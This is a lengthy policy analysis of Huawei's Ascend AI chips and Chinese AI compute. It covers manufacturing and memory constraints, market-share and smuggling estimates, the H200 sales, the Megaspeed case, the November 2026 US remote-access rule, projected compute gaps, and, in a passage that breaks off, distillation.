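Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, produces about 80% of the AI compute made by Chinese chipmakers, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its Ascend chips are therefore the best test of whether China can replace the American chips it has lost access to. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026 and is taking over much of the Chinese market, but Epoch estimates that it will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

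### From wafer to working chip

An AI chip combines memory, which holds the data, with a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Huawei designs its logic dies but needs another company to make them. American sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, which left it with SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

SMIC prints its circuits with older lithography machines. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked their sale to SMIC. SMIC therefore has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch expects TSMC's transistor density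 to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030.

Some dies also come out broken. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies drops exponentially with their size:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here A is the die's area and D is the defect density. In an illustration from Epoch, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

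This probably explains why Huawei took the odd step of making its logic dies smaller. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch's illustration, the change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, so each wafer would supply about twice as much working silicon. The trade-off is a weaker chip. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that the 950 has less processing power than its predecessor. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes around eight months from blank wafer to packaged processor, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

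Memory currently limits Huawei more than logic does. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls, and each 910C uses eight. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce HBM, so Huawei designed the 950PR, one version of its 950 chip, to use slower memory that CXMT can already make in quantity.

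The table shows how Epoch thinks Huawei will reach 1.5 million chips this year. The last column converts them into H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power), counting a 950 as roughly 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as roughly 0.76.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
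| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

(Epoch's own total is 880,000.) About two-fifths of this compute depends on foreign memory. Many of the 910C's logic dies are foreign too. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch says Huawei bought them through a shell company. Huawei's growth so far is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do alone. Epoch acknowledges that its figures for smuggled memory are speculative, because they rest on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

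Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by wiring more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72 chips. SemiAnalysis put each Ascend at a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, so with five times as many chips, Huawei's system has nearly twice the compute. It also draws almost four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware. China has plenty of electricity, but the approach also requires more chips, which are in short supply there.

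Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which has had two decades of work, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Huawei has opened much of CANN to outside developers and used scarce silicon on the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. Epoch thinks CANN could improve quickly if China's best developers keep pushing it to its limits, as American developers did with CUDA, but that this has barely begun.

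### A large share of a small supply

Analysts' figures for the Chinese market differ partly because they count different things. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Huawei will have 62% of China's "domestic AI accelerator market" in 2026. TrendForce, a market research firm that Tom's Hardware cites, expected all Chinese suppliers to take about half of the high-end chip market. Huawei can't have a larger share of the same market than all Chinese suppliers combined, so Morgan Stanley is probably counting only Chinese-made chips.

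Shipments fit that reading. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, or 28% of the total, and Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The five largest Chinese suppliers together had 47% of the total, and Huawei accounted for 60% of their shipments.

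Nvidia puts its own share much lower. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the spring that its share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero", from 95% before the controls. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Huawei's Eric Xu claimed in September that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). By IDC's count, that was not true in the first half, but it may be now. If Epoch's full-year figure is right, Huawei will ship over 900,000 chips in the second half.

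None of this conflicts with Epoch's 4%. Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is the product of two fractions:

Huawei ÷ Nvidia = (Huawei ÷ Chinese market) × (Chinese market ÷ Nvidia)

Epoch expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, 3.8% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Each row below shows how large the Chinese market would have to be for Huawei's output to make up a given share of it.

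| Huawei's share of the Chinese market | Size of that market in H100-equivalents | Market as a share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3.1 million | 14% |
| 50% | 1.8 million | 8% |
| 62% | 1.4 million | 6% |

In every row the two percentages multiply to 3.8%. The sizes are only illustrative, since analysts measure market share in chips or money, not compute. Revenue is consistent with this picture, though. Revenue of $12 billion spread over 1.5 million chips is $8,000 a chip, though Huawei may keep some of the chips for its own data centres. Epoch puts the price of one Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000.

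Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% from the first half of 2025, a loss of about 530,000 chips. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000, replacing at most about half of that number. In processing power, Huawei may have more than made up for the loss. If the missing Nvidia chips were mostly H20s, which have less than a sixth of the power of an H200, they amounted to under 90,000 H100-equivalents, while Huawei's extra chips amounted to roughly 150,000. In the Morgan Stanley figures, Huawei's Ascend 950 and a chip from its rival Cambricon also outperform the H20, generating text 50 to 150% faster.

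Huawei has largely replaced the weakened chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell, but not the stronger ones that Washington withholds. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, and smuggling remains an important source of stronger chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026, and market-share statistics may miss most of the smuggled chips.

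### What China could make alone

Epoch gets its lower figure, around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028, by counting only Ascends with Chinese-made HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so the total compute gap is nearly 200 times. By 2028, CXMT's expansion shrinks the memory gap to 11 times, but improvements in Nvidia's chips widen the gap in compute per gigabyte to 9 times, which leaves a total gap of about 100 times.

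This test is harsh because it leaves out the 950PR, which uses no HBM and accounts for half the Ascend chips that Epoch expects this year. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, as Epoch thinks likely, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output, in 2026 without foreign memory. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips without HBM, but it could change them if memory stays scarce.

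McGuire reached similar numbers with different assumptions. He generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still found its compute falling from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. Epoch has since estimated that Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, four times the figure the US Commerce Department had given Congress. McGuire's assumption for 2025 was therefore about right, but it hardly affected his conclusion because Nvidia was growing so fast. He argues for keeping the controls. Both analyses rely on the two companies' published plans, so they are not fully independent. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and Google's chips.

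*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the buildings' power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably fill them. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world, or between 3% and 12% given the uncertainty about Horinger alone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which is about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

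Horinger could still train a powerful model despite its 14-fold disadvantage against the world's largest site. Huawei has reported using about 30% of its chips' peak speed in a large training run. At that rate, Horinger could on paper complete 10^26 operations, the American government's threshold for the frontier in early 2025, in about seven weeks. However, its chips probably serve many different customers, and leading American developers have since passed that threshold.

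### Training and serving

How far Chinese chips lag behind American ones depends on whether they are running a model or training it. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored conversation from memory. Memory speed therefore often matters more than arithmetic speed, and memory is where Huawei is least behind. Training needs far more arithmetic, and thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly, so one slow or broken machine can delay all the others.

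*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) models both systems and estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when serving users and eight to ten when training. In serving, the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300. These are engineering estimates, not measurements, but Chinese developers behave as if they were true. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, still seems to keep Nvidia chips for its most important training runs. DeepSeek once tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but, according to Epoch, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a run.

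No frontier model is confirmed to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. The largest model known to have been is LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese local-commerce company Meituan. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and never had to restart from an earlier point. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. That works out to about 1.0 × 10^25 training operations, roughly the same as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

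Meituan didn't name the chip but said that each one had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and points to the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham judged the account feasible and estimated that the run took about 33 days. Independent tests place LongCat well below the leading models, near Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. LongCat shows that Chinese chips can complete a very large training run, though not one at the frontier.

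Huawei's chips could handle a frontier-scale training run, but slowly. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about seven weeks to pre-train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the same number of GB300s could do in five days. The final run may use only a fifth of the compute that goes into developing a model, so he suggests the whole project would need 50,000 to 100,000 950DTs for most of a year. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026. That would be enough for about three to six such projects if nobody used the chips for anything else. With only Chinese chips, China could probably keep a few developers near the frontier, but not as many as it has today.

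### Did the controls create the industry?

Huawei's first Ascend chips date from 2018 (Caixin Global, 2025), four years before the October 2022 controls, but the market for them was small at first. For most of that time Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and by Huang's figure they almost always did. The controls brought Huawei new customers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all placed large Ascend orders this year, and Huawei's AI chip revenue is on course to rise by 60%. Huang argues that Washington gave Huawei a $50 billion market and ended China's dependence on CUDA.

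Guaranteed customers also make it safer to invest. SMIC aims to increase production of its most advanced wafers fivefold within two years, and Huawei is adding two chip factories of its own. CXMT's shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. So much money would be unlikely to go into Chinese AI memory if Chinese companies could simply buy Nvidia chips with Korean memory inside.

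AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues the opposite by considering what would have happened without any controls on chipmaking machines. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, and probably many more since. Beijing would have invested heavily, and SMIC would likely have overtaken Samsung and Intel to become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. CXMT would also have found it easier to produce good HBM. Instead, as of mid-2025, Huawei's largest source of chips was a shell company that had obtained them illegally from Taiwan.

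AI Frontiers may be too confident in its judgement of what would have happened. Intel has EUV machines and still trails TSMC, so the machines alone are not enough. But the argument holds even if SMIC would not have come second, as long as it would have done better with the machines than without them, which is hard to dispute.

The two cases concern different controls. Limits on selling American chips gave Huawei customers, while limits on chipmaking machines and components restricted what it could make for them. Each control could have been imposed with or without the other, so there are four possible histories to compare.

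| | Nvidia free to sell in China | Chip sales restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **SMIC free to buy EUV machines** | Strong factories, but customers who prefer Nvidia | Strong factories and guaranteed customers |
| **Machine sales restricted** | Weak factories and few customers | Weak factories and guaranteed customers (what happened) |

Huawei would have gained most if the United States had restricted exports of chips but not of the equipment used to make them. The critics' claim that the controls created a Chinese rival fits that scenario better than it fits what happened, since the United States restricted both.

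Three kinds of evidence suggest that the equipment controls have mattered more to Huawei's output so far. The first is that Huawei cannot fill the orders it has. Tom's Hardware reported that its planned 750,000 950PR chips would fall short of demand and that the chip's price had already risen by about 20%. With supply this short, additional customers raise Huawei's prices before they raise its output.

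Huawei has also designed its chips around the limits on its inputs. It shrank its dies to suit SMIC's older process, and it moved half of this year's chips to slower memory as foreign HBM ran short. A lack of customers would not have led it to make either change.

The most informative comparison is between parts of the Chinese chip industry that have the same government and ambitions but different access to chipmaking machines. In older types of chip, Chinese firms can buy the machines they need, and they have expanded enough to make Western companies cut back investment, according to AI Frontiers. Something similar may be starting in hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked dies, because the American controls don't cover the main machines for it. Epoch reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such machine, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the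 last quarter. In advanced logic, where the controls do apply, SMIC's transistor density is still about half of TSMC's.

The effect of the chip controls may take longer to appear. Profits from Ascend chips and long-term orders for Chinese memory will pay for factories that open later in the decade, and today's output is a poor guide to what those factories will produce.

Beijing has also restricted Nvidia's chips itself. Caixin Global reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20's security in July 2025. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reports that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips that September, the day before Huawei announced plans for faster chips of its own. By mid-2026, Beijing was telling technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, while Washington required buyers of the H200 to use it only inside China. Buyers could not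 satisfy both rules, and Nvidia had not delivered any H200s when Tom's Hardware reported on the conflict.

McGuire read Beijing's refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. That was plausible in December 2025, but Washington then offered a much better chip and Beijing still restricted it, which looks more like protection for Huawei. Beijing is therefore responsible for some of Huawei's guaranteed market. But it might have been less eager to protect Huawei if Washington had never shown that it could cut off supplies, so the American controls probably contributed to that protection too.

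### What the projections to 2031 imply

To compensate for SMIC's older machines, Huawei's long-term plan is to split circuits across two or more stacked layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area and shortens the wires between them. Huawei is starting with phone chips this year and reports a 54% gain in density and a 41% cut in power. By 2031 it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, far beyond anything SMIC can print in one layer.

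AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips, because they are larger and hotter and every layer in a stack has to work. Epoch illustrates this with a process in which 70% of small phone dies are good. About half of two-layer phone chips would then work, compared with under 2% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei does not plan to release a folded Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship Feynman in 2028, and that chip will reportedly stack logic made on a far more advanced process. The American controls also cover some of the tools Huawei would need to improve yields and add a third layer. Epoch concludes that Ascends will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's chips until at least 2030.

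Huawei's total output could still grow enormously. In Epoch's optimistic case, which assumes far more Chinese memory than most analysts expect, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making now. The comparison with 2028 matters more for who reaches a new capability first, and it favours American developers for the rest of the decade. The comparison with Nvidia's current output is less reassuring about whether less careful developers will eventually have enough compute to build something dangerous.

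If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and American developers only Nvidia's, the lag formula implies that the present 25-fold gap in output would put Chinese developers roughly 14 months behind, and a 100-fold gap roughly 20 months. Most estimates put their actual lag well under 14 months, partly because they do not depend on Huawei alone. On Epoch's timetable, Chinese developers would still want American chips for training until at least 2030, so the United States would keep some of the leverage that people in 2022 feared it was giving up.

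## Overseas data centres, H200 sales and the November 2026 rule

American export controls have kept much less compute from Chinese developers than their wording suggests. Chinese companies can still buy American chips under licence, rent them in data centres abroad (remote access) or get them from smugglers. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates how much compute each route had supplied by about the end of 2025.

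| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, American chips supplied about two-thirds of Chinese compute, and just over half of the total came from smuggling and renting. If both routes had been closed and nothing had replaced them, Chinese developers would have had about half as much compute. That would have put them about three months further behind, according to the lag formula used for DeepSeek.

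The row for legal purchases probably understates what China bought. Nearly half of it consists of 1.5 million H20s, which count for little in H100-equivalents. But according to ChinaTalk, an H20's fast memory may make it better than an H100 at serving users.

### How good the estimates are

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, works backwards from the compute that China's AI companies seem to need and also reaches 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. But the demand-side analyst admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close agreement may be luck.

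Other estimates of China's share of world compute differ because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is about 14%.

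Smuggling is hard to measure because investigators find an unknown fraction of cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to reach its central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. One starts from the almost 300,000 alleged in indictments and press investigations, adjusts for undetected cases and false allegations, and gives about 530,000. The other estimates the size of the black market inside China and gives about 700,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from the first method's assumption that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected.

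More recent figures suggest that smuggling grew in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and network. If many of the chips are newer, they would provide considerably more compute. *No Red Flags* also finds at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in public trade statistics for 2026. Some of this trade may be innocent because the statistics include ordinary servers, but the average prices are too high for ordinary servers alone.

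Even less is known about how much compute Chinese companies rent from the cloud. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) started from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted sales to China, chips that their owners do not rent out and chips reserved for American frontier developers. That left at most 9 million that Chinese companies could be renting. Known deals account for about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

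ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This seems too pessimistic, because training needs fast links among the chips in a cluster, but the people running it can be thousands of kilometres away. Moonshot's warning about losing its overseas compute also suggests that it depends heavily on rented chips.

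### The H200

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The chip was then almost two years old, but IFP, a Washington think tank, expected it to remain very useful for frontier work throughout 2026. Of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters, 18 mainly used chips from the same generation, Hopper.

McGuire, who opposed the sale, calculated that three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally and each put its share in one place, each would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would also have doubled ChinaTalk's total for Chinese compute.

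The US government's terms made a sale of that size unlikely. The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, capped Nvidia's shipments to China at half of what it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Nvidia also had to show that the sales would not take factory capacity from American buyers, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. According to King, licences reportedly allowed each customer at most 75,000 chips. At that limit, the four companies in McGuire's example could have bought 300,000 chips in total, a tenth of what he assumed.

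Beijing was the larger obstacle to H200 sales in practice, because its order to use Nvidia hardware only abroad conflicted with Washington's licences. The first H200s did not arrive until August 2026, and Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

Sales were small and short-lived. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had sold $2.4 billion of chips to China and stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left China out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter. At an assumed $30,000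 a chip, it would pay for about 80,000 H200s, less than 3% of McGuire's three million.

Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China although it still had American approval. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, says national security is "making major changes in our marketplace", which suggests that the company was worried about more than its licences.

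Jensen Huang argues that chip sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but neither government allowed enough sales to test this.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows that renting chips can be hard to tell apart from smuggling them. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba nevertheless signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed then raised and spent billions of dollars on AI chips. Its suppliers did not need licences because it was formally a Singaporean company.

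Renting those chips to Alibaba was generally legal at the time. Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000, which seem to be mostly from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. That is a sixth of its central estimate for all smuggling into China. No court has established where the missing chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

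The US government was slow to act. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the office that enforces export controls. On 23 November 2026, after the affair became a public scandal, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which restricts exports to those listed.

A Senate hearing on 3 December did not establish how many chips had been diverted. Huang testified that he probably learned around 2025 that people might be smuggling some Nvidia chips into China, and that he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received but, McGuire reports, did not get a figure.

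### What the November 2026 rule covers

Washington could have restricted remote access years earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggested that the government might have held back on purpose. Renting computing power to Chinese companies lets the government see what they are doing, brings American cloud companies business, and leaves Washington able to cut off their access later.

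The first of these benefits was mostly theoretical, since King knows of no cloud company that tells the government how much it rents to Chinese customers. The third was real, because a government can stop a data centre from renting out a chip but can't recall one that Nvidia has sold.

It did so with a rule that the Commerce Department filed on 16 November and that took effect three days later. The main provisions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), are:

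- Companies need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide case by case.
- The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
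- Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence whoever the final user is, because the government sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter reports the shipment.
- Chip designers in China and other restricted countries have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign factories.

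The threshold for "significant" compute is low. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure American rules use for chips, or about 760 H100s. Training DeepSeek's V3 on that many chips would have taken about five months, and a run at the American government's 2025 frontier threshold would have taken a decade. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a project across linked sites.

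The rule had effects before officials could decide many licence applications. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks had paused loans for related projects, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

Chinese companies may still legally rent small amounts of compute, and any amount for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so someone has to check what customers use them for. Officials can also grant licences generously, and under a case-by-case policy, a later administration could approve what this one refuses.

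The largest gap is inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports, and a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. A Chinese company can therefore build a data centre in America and use it from China, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Closing that gap may require new legislation. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures to strengthen export controls by the end of the year, including a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

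### Two futures for the compute gap

Rhodium Group's two scenarios both assume that Washington closes the unregulated routes. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies can still rent American chips through the large American cloud companies, while under the strict policy they lose both that access and the H200 licences.

The table gives Rhodium's estimates of how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies can use. The months in brackets come from the lag formula in the discussion of DeepSeek and are only illustrative.

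| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (8 months) | 5 times (7 months) | 3 times (5 months) |
| Strict | 12 times (11 months) | 17 times (12 months) | 5 times (7 months) |

The gap in 2027 depends mainly on American policy, because China can't build many new chip factories by then. By 2030 the success of those factories matters just as much. In Rhodium's model, Chinese companies have 6% as much compute as American companies in 2030 if enforcement is strict and Chinese chip production is weak. Letting them rent American chips raises that to 20%, and so does strong domestic production. With both, they have 33%.

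So strict enforcement could also defeat itself. If it pushed Chinese production from the weak case to the strong case, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the transactional policy with weak production. The United States would have given up the revenue and leverage for an extra lead that had disappeared by the end of the decade. But strict enforcement would have to raise Chinese production a great deal to have this effect, and a larger market would not quickly give Huawei the memory and chipmaking machines it lacks.

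How much the early advantage matters depends on when AI becomes most dangerous or most decisive. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building more capable AI with less and less human work. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls think this could happen soon and give the leader a decisive advantage, so a 12-fold gap in 2027 would matter more than anything that happens in 2030. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China slows too. Huang and other opponents of tight controls expect more gradual change. In that case, a temporary lead would matter less and the gap in 2030 would matter more.

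Rhodium expects an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting. China would then continue to build its own chip industry, and the United States would not get the full lead or the full revenue.

### Leaky controls or failed denial?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concedes that the controls bought time but argues that they also taught Chinese companies to make progress without large numbers of chips. The estimates of smuggling and renting weaken that argument. If more than half of China's compute came through those two routes, its recent models were built under leaky controls and are poor evidence of what Chinese developers could do if Washington really cut them off.

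Supporters of the controls can take this reasoning too far. If they attribute every Chinese success to leaks, no result could count against the policy. Governments also have to choose among controls they can enforce, and all of those allow some leakage.

The next year should provide a better test. If the November rule holds, Rhodium's strict scenario and the lag formula together predict that Chinese developers will fall about three months further behind. If the gap does not widen, the claim that compute matters less than people thought will look much stronger. However, American developers have made distillation harder at the same time, so the rule's effect will be harder to isolate.

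AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Multiplying the two effects implies a compute gap of 6.4 times, close to Rhodium's 6. On this account, most of the present gap comes from lower spending rather than the controls, and the higher price adds only about two months to the lag.

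McGuire would object that the controls themselves affect spending. He argues that Chinese cloud companies invest little mainly because they cannot get the chips to fill large data centres. The surge in Ascend orders partly supports him, since Chinese companies have bought more domestic chips as these became available. But American companies also earn far more revenue from AI, so a large gap in spending would probably remain without the controls.

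Leaky controls can move only a little of the frontier from Chinese to American developers, so their composition effect is small whichever side is more careful. But Beijing reacts to the threat of being cut off as well as to the chips it loses, and it can start replacing American suppliers long before the restrictions reduce its supply. Leaky controls may therefore provoke much of the response that critics fear, even though they achieve only part of the delay that supporters want.

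### Do refused buyers turn to China?

Critics of the controls also worry that if a Malaysian or Brazilian company has to wait for an American licence, it might buy from Huawei instead, and the restrictions would then help a rival supplier grow.

McGuire found no evidence that, by late 2025, any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI cluster outside China. The 35,000 Nvidia GB300s that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates that year had about half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China. A buyer that Washington refuses may want to switch to Huawei, which has few chips to offer for now. That could change if Huawei's output grows as fast as the most optimistic forecasts suggest. McGuire also warned that large sales of H200s to China could let its cloud companies start building abroad sooner, so loosening the controls carries a similar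 risk.

Chinese models are spreading abroad, often on American hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives those models a platform. The November rule seems not to affect most of this use, because it covers compute provided to or for Chinese companies. A Malaysian company, for example, can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips for its own customers.

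## Distillation as a substitute for compute

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips through distillation, in which they put questions to a stronger American model (the "teacher") and train their own weaker model (the "student") on the answers. This requires no smugglers, licences or foreign data centres. Distillation resembles remote access because the teacher's chips do much of the expensive computing, but the Chinese developer gets finished answers instead of chip time.

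### Why answers are cheaper than exploration

Distillation originally meant training a student to match the probabilities that a teacher assigns to every possible next token. Most people now use the word for something simpler, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Developers collect a stronger model's text, usually through an API (the interface through which companies sell access to a model), and train their own model to predict it. If q is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, training minimises:

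loss = −sum of log(q)

This is the same calculation as in ordinary training, applied to better text.

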